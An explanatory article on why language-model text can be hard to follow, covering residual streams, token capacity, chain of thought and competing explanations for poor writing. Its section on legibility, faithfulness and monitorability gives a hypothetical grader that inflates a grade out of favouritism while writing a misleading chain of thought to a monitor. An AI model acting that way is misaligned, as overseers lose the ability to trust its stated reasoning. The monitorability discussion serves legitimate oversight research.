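# Why language-model text can be hard to follow, and what it shows about the model's internal reasoning

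## How a model's internal states become text

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, by computing which piece is likely to come next. Most are transformers, a type of neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, changes them in stages and converts the result back into text. People normally see only the text, and some of it is hard to follow. One explanation is that the numbers inside the model stand for things that ordinary language expresses badly. Another is that the model could have expressed the same content plainly but wrote poorly.

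Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what the model's internal numbers are and how they become words. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out that researchers can record the output of every component inside a model, but that these recordings alone do not explain how the model works.

### One token through the model

Before a transformer processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, word fragments or single characters (Quanta Magazine, 2025). A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use, often around 100,000 entries. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, that it learned in training. In a mid-sized model, this vector might hold 4,096 numbers.

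In the unfinished sentence "She poured the tea into a", the last token is "a". Its embedding, a vector that is the same in every sentence, contains no information about tea. The model adds information about the token's position and passes the vector through a stack of layers, say 32 of them. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier positions (here, that someone is pouring tea), and another network processes this position's vector alone. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes, researchers call the running vector the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a shared communication channel that every component reads from and writes to by addition.

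After the last layer the model compares the finished vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary held only "cup", "mug" and "bowl", with scores of 5, 4 and 2. The probabilities would be about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The program then samples, meaning it draws one token at random with those probabilities. If it draws "cup", the program adds it to the text, the model looks up its embedding, and the process starts again from the bottom layer.

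*Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a loop of two steps. The model first computes a vector cₜ = f(x, y₁…yₜ) from the prompt x and the tokens written so far, y₁…yₜ. It then draws the next token, yₜ₊₁, from a distribution g that depends on cₜ alone. The vector may have represented several plausible continuations, or real uncertainty about which was right, and *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess reasoning, observes that committing to a single word discards the rest. In the tea example, the next position receives "cup" as its input, with no sign that "mug" had one chance in four.

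### How much a token can carry

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 therefore carries at most about 16.6 bits on average. *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, makes this calculation and compares the result with the thousands of numbers in the residual stream. A token carries less information on average when some options are much more likely than others, and the choice among cup, mug and bowl carries only about one bit.

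A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, roughly 3,900 times the most that one token can carry. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives a similar comparison for a smaller vector, with about 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for the vector. Such figures can make it seem that text conveys almost nothing of what the model has computed.

They overstate the loss, because a vector can hold much less information than its size in memory suggests. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) puts the capacity of m vectors at m × d_eff × log₂ B, where d_eff is the number of coordinates that effectively count and B is the number of distinguishable values each can take. The figure of 65,536 assumes that all 4,096 coordinates count and that every stored value means something different. In practice, much of the vector is redundant. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*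 (2025) estimated that representations vary along about 5 to 38 dimensions in models whose vectors have 768 to 4,096. Even 38 dimensions at a full 16 bits each would hold only 608 bits, about 37 tokens' worth. This is a rough guide at best, because the estimate comes from particular sets of questions, and a model handling all kinds of text would presumably use more dimensions.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured directly how much information one vector can carry. They kept a model's weights fixed, placed one adjustable vector in front of its input and tuned that vector until the model reproduced a chosen passage from it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of the tokens correct. Ordinary prose is partly predictable, so the model could produce some of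 each passage without the vector's help. The vector itself contributed about 4,900 bits for passages from books and about 4,500 bits for strings of random words, which are hard to predict.

So the measured capacity is around 7% of the nominal 65,536 bits, but still close to 300 times what a single token can carry. The gap between vector and token may be smaller in normal use, because an optimiser packed these vectors as full as it could, and the experiment does not show that a model packs its own vectors that way. Much of what a model's vectors do hold, such as grammatical detail about the current word, may also be irrelevant to the problem at hand.

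A model can write more than one token, and a passage of 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,300 bits. A forum post, *The case against continuous chain of thought neuralese*, argues that tokens gain further expressive power in combination. It also argues that having to choose a definite token is useful because the rounding removes small errors that would otherwise build up over thousands of steps, much as a digital relay cleans a signal before sending it on. The post offers no experiment for this, but it is a fair objection to treating every discarded bit as a loss.

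### What has to pass through the text

The bit count also leaves out a second route by which information reaches later positions. The model stores intermediate results from each layer at each position, and attention at later positions reads them. When the model processes "cup", it can still use much of what it computed at "a", including any information about mugs in the middle layers.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a restriction on this route in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. Only layers above a given layer can read what that layer produced at an earlier position, and the model never stores the top layer's output. Suppose a 32-layer model is working through a long calculation and an intermediate total first appears at layer 30. At later positions, only layers 31 and 32 can use the stored total. If the next stage of the calculation needs twenty layers, the model has to either write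 the total out as a token, which re-enters at the bottom layer, or compute it again.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps in a transformer must at some point pass through written text. The argument fails for experimental designs that feed a vector straight back to the bottom layer without turning it into a word. It also applies only to long series of steps, so a good deal of shorter computation could happen without appearing in the text.

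Some evidence suggests that the content of the text helps the model reason, beyond the extra computation that writing allows. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the correct answer from a model's final-layer vector, mainly in the Qwen2.5-7B family of open models. On reasoning tasks, the vectors changed substantially as the model wrote. In counterfactual experiments, the meaning of the written tokens accounted for most of the change, and additional computation alone was not enough to improve the vectors.

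### Concepts as directions

An internal representation is a pattern of numbers inside the model that stands for something, such as a concept or an intermediate result. Researchers often look for a concept as a direction in the space of possible vectors, given by a fixed vector v of length one. The strength of the concept in a given state h is the dot product h·v, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

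With three numbers instead of 4,096, let h = (3, 1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The concept's strength in h is the dot product of h and v, which is 1.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times v from h leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose dot product with v is zero. This removes the concept and leaves any part of h at right angles to v unchanged.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ran a similar experiment on a model that was checking computer code for security flaws. They found a direction in the model's internal state associated with the step of identifying a flaw, and held the state along that direction at an average value. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases for each of five random directions. The step disappeared from the model's text in 13 of the 27 cases where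 it had appeared. The verdict result is only suggestive (p = 0.051), and the results for random directions show that disturbing a model almost anywhere will change some answers.

The model compares its finished state with a stored vector for each token, and these vectors also define directions. The arithmetic does not require a concept's direction to line up with that of any single word. A concept that matches no single word may still be easy to state in a sentence.

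### Chain of thought, summary and final answer

Many current models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they write the final answer addressed to the user. They produce both by the same mechanism. Users often cannot see the chain of thought, and text that a product labels "thinking" or similar may be something other than the chain of thought.

Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, and many of the models return no thinking text unless asked. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models also provide summaries but not the raw text. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Polished or clumsy wording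 in a summary is therefore poor evidence about the wording of the original chain of thought. For their own experiments, Li and colleagues used models with public weights, where they could read the original.

### What training rewards

Models first learn to predict text that people wrote. Korbak and colleagues argue that this gives them a strong "natural language prior", a tendency to use words in the chain of thought much as people use them. They concede that a model could in principle give its tokens entirely different meanings. Whether the tendency lasts depends on later training.

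In training on human preference, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce text that the second model scores highly. An answer that people cannot follow tends to lose the comparison. Training with verifiable rewards checks only the result, such as whether a number is correct or code passes its tests. If the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, three lines of division earn the same reward as a page of careful explanation if both end in 21.

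When the reward depends only on the result, the chain of thought is not graded, and training changes it only according to how it contributes to that result. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) judged that such training had so far shaped the chain of thought less than the original training on human text had. They expected the chain of thought to still be quite readable, but cautioned that much more reasoning training might change that.

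Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a reason to expect the change to be limited. Training adjusts a network through small corrections that pass backwards through its calculations, but they cannot pass through the random draw of a token. Reinforcement learning therefore searches mostly among texts that derive from the model's original training, rather than directly shaping the tokens into a private code. Because the same network writes the chain of thought and the final answer, rewarding answers that people like can also affect the chain of thought, as Korbak and colleagues note.

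### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow what a text says. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes it from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the result. A passage can be clear throughout and still leave out an essential step.

Faithfulness is how accurately a model's stated reasoning describes what produced its answer. Li and colleagues set a demanding standard for it, requiring that the model's internal state encode the content of a stated step and that this encoding help cause the output. Monitorability is how well a monitor, which may be a person or another program, can predict properties of a model's behaviour, here from its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests for monitorability.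 *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes such tests as checking, for example, whether a monitor can tell that an action might be harmful.

A hypothetical example shows how the three can differ. A model is grading a school essay, and the file includes a note that the pupil is the headteacher's daughter. The model gives the essay an A, but would have given it a B without the note. A monitor checks the grading for favouritism.

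If the chain of thought reads "The thesis is clear and the evidence is well chosen, so this is an A", it is legible but unfaithful, and it gives the monitor no evidence of the favouritism. If it reads "hd dtr, B→A", it is faithful but barely legible. A program that can decode the shorthand will detect the favouritism, but a busy teacher may not, so monitorability depends on the monitor. The model might also write "She is the headteacher's daughter, but I will ignore that. The thesis is clear, so A." This is legible but false. It can still be monitorable if the monitor has found in earlier cases that such a disclaimer often accompanies a raised grade.

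## The competing explanations and what each predicts

The note "hd dtr, B→A" in the grading example is hard to read, but anyone who knows the case can expand it to "the pupil is the headteacher's daughter, so the grade goes up from B to A." The expanded version keeps the note's full meaning, so the problem is poor writing. The rival explanation, the representation gap, would apply if the model's concept had no adequate or short expression in human language.

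Poor writing by a language model has at least three possible causes, each of which has its defenders. Compression shortens the text because training or limited space favours fewer tokens. Audience mismatch produces text that suits a reader with the model's memory and context. Drift moves the model's wording away from ordinary usage because nothing in training kept it there.

### The representation gap

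Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that human words fit machine concepts badly. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, each with some concepts the other lacks. They expect a careful look to reveal differences even between concepts that seem to match. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a single neuron whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The neuron probably does not track exactly what people mean by sentiment, though the label "sentiment neuron" can lead them to assume it does.

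Their best-known example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a pattern on the board that no human had thought of and that people still don't understand. The evidence from chess is firmer. In 2023 Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to four top grandmasters, who were able to learn them.

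Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as machines outperform people, because people do not yet know how to do what such machines do. They compare the problem to translation. Dutch has the word "gezelligheid" for a warm, cosy and sometimes friendly atmosphere, while English needs a phrase. They propose coining new words for machine concepts, and they tested the idea by training invented words for use in a model's input.

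They also concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. But they object that a conversation becomes unwieldy if the speakers have to describe a house every time they want to mention one. The disagreement is then mostly about length, and claiming that a concept has no short expression in ordinary language is much weaker than claiming it can't be expressed at all.

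The argument does not by itself explain why prose is hard to follow. Hewitt and colleagues write about how people can understand and control models, and they do not claim that strange concepts cause strange sentences. AlphaGo wrote no sentences, and anyone could see its 37th move on the board even though the reason for it was obscure. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, whereas language models start from text that people wrote, so they are more likely to share human concepts. But training with verifiable rewards resembles AlphaZero's training in one respect, because it rewards only the result. If language models do acquire concepts that people lack, mathematics and code are plausible places to look for them.

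### Compression

People who write for others have to balance their own effort against the reader's. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) argues that this balance has shaped human language, and that models learn it by predicting human text. Later training with verifiable rewards on mathematics, code and reasoning can disrupt it, and the model also has limited space to work in. The paper proposes that these conditions favor packing more information into fewer words, even when that makes the text harder to read.

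The constructions they single out save words but are hard for readers. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar", and "this asymmetry bites" is shorter than "this asymmetry causes a problem". A stack of nouns such as "reader-patience budget" replaces a clause, but the reader has to work out which noun modifies which.

The hypothesis makes a sharper prediction about optional words, such as "that" in "I'm sure that she left". Psycholinguists have found that English speakers are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which spreads the information more evenly and gives the listener time. A writer under pressure to save tokens would instead drop "that" everywhere, and a small model that Clark and colleagues trained with a penalty on length moved in this direction.

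Clark and colleagues tie the pressure to write briefly to verifiable rewards, because training on human preference tends to favour longer answers. This doesn't explain why final answers would also be terse, since a few extra words there add little length compared with a long chain of thought. The likely explanation is that the same network writes both, so a habit rewarded in the chain of thought can carry over to the answer. They present their account of the largest models as a hypothesis. To confirm it, they would need to study those models during later training, which they could not do at scale.

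### Audience mismatch

In September 2026, Jackson Kernion, an engineer responsible for fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude models, gave a different explanation. He said the models that followed Claude Opus 4.6 wrote less well because Anthropic had concentrated more on mathematics and code, and had also trained them heavily in writing technical explanations for other AI models, so they learned to write for those readers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his account in *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* ("Anthropic engineer explains why Claude's writing got worse", 2026).

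A model reading an explanation has far more working memory than a person and picks up subtler cues, so text that suits a model seems overloaded to a person. Kernion compared such text to the speech of people who talk only within their own group, which they understand well but outsiders find confusing.

Research on reading supports the idea that language models and people differ as audiences. Clark and colleagues point out that models can attend fully to very long texts, while human memory loses detail and favours recent text. Several studies they cite found that language models match human reading behaviour better when researchers restrict the models' memory.

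Audience mismatch can make even long, grammatical sentences hard to follow. Suppose a model spends three hours on a faulty payment system, revises its findings twice, and then reports, "The second cause was misattributed in the earlier analysis, and the correction strengthens the case for the original fix." This is adequate for a reader who has followed the whole session but useless to a manager who never saw the earlier analysis. Restoring dropped words would not help, because the manager doesn't know what happened earlier in the session.

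According to IT之家, Kernion attributed the problem to the training rewards, some of which favour text that models understand while others favour text that people understand. On this account, more training on mathematics and code has to be balanced by deliberately rewarding concise, readable explanations. Kernion said that Anthropic had struck a better balance in Claude Opus 5.5, but did not claim that it wrote better than Opus 4.6.

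This is the best-informed account of Claude in particular, because it comes from someone who trains the models. It is still an explanation after the fact. Opus 5.5 differs from its predecessors in many ways, and Kernion reported no experiment in which Anthropic changed only the intended reader. The account also overlaps with the compression explanation, since a reader with a large memory tolerates dense text.

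### Drift and borrowed shorthand

When training rewards only the final result, a model gets no correction for using words oddly in its chain of thought, whereas a person in conversation would notice the listener's confusion and rephrase. A word's use can therefore shift during training with nothing to reverse the change. The resulting text may be no shorter than ordinary English and no richer in meaning.

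The usual example is OpenAI's reasoning model o3, whose chain of thought contained strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Repeating a word takes extra space and doesn't obviously express a subtler idea, so drift looks more likely than compression or a new, more expressive language.

Much of the odd text from other models may have a simpler source, the notes people write while working something out. DeepSeek V3.2 is an example. It is an open Chinese model whose developers penalized length and rewarded keeping to one language. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, its chain of thought begins in fairly complete sentences. Later it drops verbs and the spaces after commas, and abbreviates the animals' names.

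These abbreviations often use more tokens than the full words, which is evidence against the explanation that the model invented them to save tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, "Fish" is one and "Fs" is two, and "Cat" and "Ct" are one each. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the full words restored. The model seems to have copied the habit from people, who save effort by writing "Dg" by hand.

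Stray Chinese words in chains of thought also suggest human origins. Most make sense where they appear, such as 至少, "at least". But in one case a model wrote 也不知到, which is meaningless, instead of 也不知道, "also don't know". The final characters are both pronounced *dào*, so a person typing by sound could easily choose the wrong one. Since a model does not type, it presumably learned the error from text that people typed.

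This evidence is stronger on where the shorthand came from than on why the model uses it. A length penalty could push a model towards the general style of human notes, which drop verbs and are shorter overall, even if some abbreviations in that style waste tokens. The comparison of 92 with 89 also covers only one passage. Even if the shorthand came from human notes, it may still be hard to follow, just as many people cannot follow their own notes from a year ago.

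Researchers disagree about whether drift is the normal result of rewarding only correct answers. Those who think so point to DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained without examples of readable reasoning. Its text was messy enough that DeepSeek added such examples when training its successor, R1. They suspect that other companies' models stay readable partly because of similar, undisclosed training. Sceptics answer that o3 is an outlier, and that many models from other companies, some more capable, reason in fairly ordinary English. They add that no observation could count against the theory if undisclosed training can explain every readable model.

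The training history of o3 complicates both positions. The repeated strings seem to have come largely from safety training, which OpenAI applied to the chain of thought after the main reasoning training. Before the safety training, the text had few repetitions but already used some words in shifted senses. The repetitions are therefore a poor guide to what rewarding correct answers does by itself, and the shifted senses are a better one.

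### Several causes in one passage

Suppose a coding model reports, "Guard wedges on stale-lease retry; marinade path unaffected." A plain version might be "When a worker restarts after its lock on the file has expired, the safety check hangs. The slower backup route still works."

Compression would explain the missing articles and stacked nouns. Audience mismatch would explain "stale-lease retry" if the phrase refers to something the model found an hour earlier, and drift would explain "marinade" if the model has come to use the word for a slow backup route. All three explanations can be true of this one line, and a representation gap could still explain another part of the same report, so it makes more sense to ask what made a particular phrase hard to follow than to look for a single explanation of a model's style.

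### What would have to be true for the gap to explain hard text

For the representation gap to explain a hard passage, four things must be true of the same concept:

1. The model has an internal representation of it.
2. That representation affects what the model writes or decides.
3. Nobody can paraphrase the concept plainly at a reasonable length.
4. The hard passage is about that concept.

Suppose a model that comments on chess games writes, "The c-file breathes late here." Researchers find a direction in its internal states that is strong in one family of positions and weak in others, and the pattern holds in positions they did not use to find it. The concept then exists inside the model. To show that it affects the recommended move, they change the direction's strength and check whether the move changes more than it does when they change random directions. They need this comparison because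 changing random directions can also change some answers, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiment on computer code.

Next, a coach tries a paraphrase: "Black's rook will become active on the c-file, but only after the queens come off." The paraphrase works if club members can use it to pick out the same positions as the model. In that case, the original was poorly written, however unusual the internal state behind it. If neither this sentence nor a full paragraph lets them pick out those positions, the gap becomes more credible.

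Even then, the concept might have nothing to do with the phrase. The model could represent chess positions in a powerful way that can't be put into words, while "breathes late" is only an odd way to say that a rook becomes active slowly. To connect the two, researchers would have to show that weakening the representation removes or changes the phrase, and that strengthening it makes similar phrases appear elsewhere.

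"Reasonable length" needs a definition before the test begins, or either side can interpret the result in its own favor. The definition should account for repeated use. If a concept takes 40 words to explain and comes up ten times in a report, spelling it out each time takes 400 words, while defining it once and then using a one-word label takes 50. Human specialists often do this, and the new words that Hewitt and colleagues recommend serve the same purpose. A missing word therefore does not force anyone to write obscurely. If the model used an undefined label when a 40-word explanation would have been enough, it wrote poorly.

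Rich internal states do not by themselves explain why a model's text can be hard to follow. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much a vector can hold, not what it holds when a model writes a given sentence. A model's clearest sentences come from vectors of the same size as its most obscure ones, so size cannot explain the difference. Similarly, a person can recognise a friend's face from details that no description would capture and still easily write "Anna came in at six", because the sentence is not about those details.

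### Five tests and their predicted results

Five kinds of test can help researchers choose between the explanations: paraphrasing a hard passage in plain language, removing odd text from a chain of thought, decoding the model's internal states into words, teaching the supposed concept to a person, and retraining the model to write readably. For each explanation, the table lists the test results to expect if that explanation were the main cause.

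| Test | Representation gap | Compression | Audience mismatch | Drift | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | Loses content or becomes very long | Keeps the content and is somewhat longer | Keeps the content once the writer adds missing context | Keeps the content once the writer replaces or drops odd words | Yes, between the gap and poor writing; only weakly among the three causes |
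| Removal of the odd text | Results get worse, and plain wording does not restore them | Results get worse, and the full wording restores them | Results get worse if the text held needed context; plain wording restores them | No change if the words are idle; otherwise plain wording restores results | **No**, if researchers only delete text; partly, if they also try plain wording |
| Decoding of internal states | Decoded words miss something that affects the output | Decoded words give the unshortened version | Decoded words supply the missing context | Odd words decode to ordinary meanings or to nothing useful | **No**, by itself |
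| Teaching the concept to a person | Many examples teach it; a short explanation does not | A short explanation is enough | The background is enough | A glossary is enough | Yes, between the gap and poor writing, if the concept is the one in the passage |
| Retraining for readability | Text becomes clear only by losing content, accuracy or brevity | Text becomes clear and longer, with equal accuracy | Text becomes clear once rewards reflect human readers | Ordinary words return, with equal accuracy | Partly; a model may also write less of its reasoning down |

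Paraphrasing is the easiest and most direct test. Clark and colleagues automate it with a program that translates each sentence into Japanese and back, which is meant to change the wording but keep the meaning. If a difficult construction becomes rarer afterwards, the model had a more ordinary way to say the same thing and did not use it.

This reasoning assumes that the paraphrase keeps the original meaning. A translation program given only the sentence may turn an obscure phrase into a fluent one that means something else. A stricter test would check whether readers can do as much with the paraphrase as an informed reader can with the original, such as finding the same bug or choosing the same chess positions. Whoever writes the paraphrase also needs the model's full context, because without it, audience mismatch can be mistaken for a concept that is hard to translate.

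If deleting odd text lowers accuracy, the model was using that text. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model would also use a compressed note or a word with a shifted meaning. Replacing the odd text with plain wording is more informative, although a model may do worse with the replacement simply because it has had less practice reasoning in that style.

A clear sentence from a decoder that turns internal states into words shows that the content was expressible, but a vague one could mean either that the concept is hard to put into words or that the decoder is poor, and the output alone isn't enough to tell which. Teaching people the concept through examples avoids this problem. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts showed that this can work, but their success isn't evidence about how to interpret text, because AlphaZero did not produce any.

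None of the five tests separates compression, audience mismatch and drift very well. Separating them would require training several copies of one model in different ways: one penalised for length, one rewarded for explanations that other models understand, and one rewarded only for correct answers, with no limit on length. If only the copy penalised for length became hard to read, compression would be the likely cause. If the copy rewarded only for correct answers also departed from ordinary usage, that would be evidence of drift.

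## Measuring how hard final answers are to read

In October 2026 Clark and colleagues applied the paraphrase test to more than 2,400 replies and essays by language models. They counted constructions that tend to slow readers down, and checked whether they became rarer when a program paraphrased the text. In a second experiment they trained a small model to test whether a penalty on length could produce such constructions. They did not ask anyone to read the replies or essays. An earlier study of legal contracts did test readers, and its design can be adapted to model text.

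### Seven measures of difficulty

The measures come from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Earlier experiments had linked each measured feature to slower or less accurate reading, and Clark and colleagues also had reason to think that each feature could let a text use fewer words.

| Measure | Example from a model | Why it slows readers |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "leave the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, and no "that" marks the start of the clause |
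| Noun used as a verb | "Austin has unusually high inventory, which cushions price spikes" | The reader has to reclassify a word that is usually a noun |
| Inanimate subject with a verb that usually needs a living one | "A song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item" | Readers use animacy as a clue to sentence structure, and a mismatch can make them reanalyse the sentence |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
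| Long dependency | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | The reader has to hold "guitar" in memory for eight words before reaching "teaches" |
| Unattested word pair | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Readers slow down at words they did not expect |
| High trigram perplexity | "not really a gear trap" | Words are hard to predict from the two before them |

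Stacked nouns can mislead readers as well as slow them down. In the headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", the squad seems to be helping a dog bite someone. Object relative clauses reverse the usual English order. In "the house the contractors built", the reader doesn't learn how the house and the contractors are related until the final verb. The alternative, "the house that was built by the contractors", is longer, so Clark and colleagues expected a model under pressure to save words to prefer the object relative and to drop "that" from it.

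A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject, and its length is the distance between them. Long sentences leave room for longer links, so a model could score badly just by writing long sentences. To correct for this, Clark and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by length and gave each group a fixed weight that was the same for every writer. Suppose a writer's links average two words in short sentences and three in long ones. If the weights are 0.3 for short sentences and 0.7 for long ones, the writer scores 2.7 whether most of their sentences are short or long. Clark and colleagues left out sentences of more than 30 words, which probably include some of the hardest to read.

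### The models and the human comparison

Nine of the 14 models were at or near the frontier: four Claude models from Anthropic (Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and its successor Opus 5.5), three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), and two open Chinese models (Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5). The other five were small open models at different stages of training, two from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and three from the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 family.

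Twelve of the models each held ten conversations, 120 in all, on topics such as learning the guitar at 40 or deciding whether to rent or buy a home. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user, and most conversations ran to 12 replies. The nine larger models also each worked on five public Python projects, for 45 coding sessions in all. They looked for bugs, fixed them and answered questions from a simulated project owner who did not know the code in detail. Each of the 14 models also wrote ten essays for each of seven school assignments, 980 essays in all.

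Clark and colleagues analysed only the last text a model wrote in reply to each message. They excluded code blocks and any text the model wrote between tool calls. Their results therefore apply to final answers, and claims about the chain of thought need separate evidence.

The human writing used for comparison was film and television subtitles for conversation, posts from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites for coding, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. All nine larger models used more inanimate subjects with animate verbs and more rare word sequences than people did. In conversation, most also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more object relatives without "that".

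Some of these matches are loose. Film dialogue rarely explains topics like mortgages, so a model that explains them will use more stacked nouns because of the topic alone. For inanimate subjects and rare word sequences, the human figures come only from the student essays, because Clark and colleagues either did not score the other human texts on these measures or had already used them as the reference. A well-read adult might also write rarer word pairs than a good school pupil.

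### Translation into Japanese and back

The second comparison avoids the problem of matching subjects by comparing each answer with a paraphrase of itself, made by translating the answer into Japanese and back. Clark and colleagues used a translation program called NLLB-200. If "the book the professor wrote" comes back as "the book that the professor wrote", the translation has restored the optional word "that" without changing the meaning.

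In all three settings, answers from nearly all of the larger models contained more unattested word pairs and had higher perplexity than their paraphrases. The answers also largely contained more nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relatives without "that", but they contained fewer object relatives with "that". This difference fits compression better than a general tendency toward complicated grammar, which should have made both kinds of object relative more common.

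The differences were smaller in the essays. Dependencies stayed the same length or grew slightly longer after translation, and stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models. Each essay answered a single prompt, and Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may encourage denser writing. Audience mismatch could also explain the difference, because over a dozen replies a model accumulates context that it may wrongly treat as shared. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the essays also differed in subject and style.

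Some of the measured change must come from the translation program. Such programs favour common forms and strip out an author's style, so they would make rare word pairs less frequent even in good human prose. Japanese relative clauses have no equivalent of "that" or "which", so whether one appears in the translation back into English depends on the program.

A direct control would run human writing through the same translator. The small models provide a partial control, because the Llama models and the base and instruct versions of Olmo changed least even though the same translator handled their text. The translator's general effect on text therefore can't explain all of the change in the larger models, and the differences between models are more informative than the drop for any one model.

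The program also processed only one sentence at a time, so a fluent result may have lost the original meaning. Clark and colleagues repeated the procedure with Russian and with a second translation program, and compared the lengths of the results. Comparing lengths can show that a sentence has lost half its words, but not that "cache" has become "hiding place".

### Results by model family

The three Olmo models allow the closest comparison between stages of training because they are the same size and come from the same developer. The effects on word sequences were smallest for the base model, which had learned only to predict text, larger for the instruct model, and largest for Olmo Think, which had learned to reason at length. Translation changed Olmo Think's text as much as it changed the frontier models' text. This suggests that the unusual wording comes more from later training than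 from the original training on human text.

The comparison is flawed, though, because a formatting error kept Olmo Think from receiving the system prompt that Clark and colleagues had written for it. It ran with its built-in prompt instead. The instruct and reasoning models also differ in many ways, so the measures can't isolate the effect of verifiable rewards.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in each of three settings). In eight of them, the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a given model would do better in at least 19 of 21 about once in 9,000 tries. The comparisons are not independent, since unattested pairs and perplexity measure nearly the same thing in the same text, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for such a consistent pattern.

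*AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) takes the improvement as a sign that readability is a choice in training. This agrees with Kernion's account of a better balance in Opus 5.5 and counts against the view that a capable model has to write hard-to-read text. But nobody checked whether Opus 5.5's answers contained as much as Opus 5's, and a model can become easier to read by leaving out the difficult parts.

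Coding sessions ended early if a model's final replies reached about 8,000 tokens in total. Only three of the 45 sessions reached that limit, all of them with Opus 5. A model can evidently write densely and still write a lot, so the length of an answer is not a reliable sign of how compressed it is.

### Training a small model to be brief

To test whether pressure on length could cause such wording, Clark and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. For example, the description might list the event as mailing, the person doing it as "he", the recipient as "the kids" and the object as "a book". "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" were both correct, but the first is one token shorter.

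They gave each answer the reward

R = c × f − λL

Here c is 1 if the sentence is correct and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if it has the right format and 0 otherwise, L is its length in tokens, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per token. With λ = 0.03, a correct sentence of seven tokens earns 0.79 and one of eight tokens earns 0.76.

At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of eight prompts. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If half of the 16 answers to a prompt used the shorter sentence and half the longer, the average reward would be 0.775, and each short answer would score only 0.015 above it. This advantage is small, but it favors the shorter sentence every time, and training lasted 500 steps.

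A second setting, β (beta), controlled how strongly the training held the model to its original habits. If training runs until it settles, and both versions of a sentence are correct, the theory predicts

log(new odds of short) = log(old odds of short) + λΔ/β

where Δ is the number of tokens saved. Suppose the model began by choosing each version half the time, and β is 0.04. With λ = 0.01, a saving of one token raises the share of short versions to about 56%. With λ = 0.1 it rises to about 92%. When β is zero, nothing holds the model to its old habits, and the shift can continue for as long as training does.

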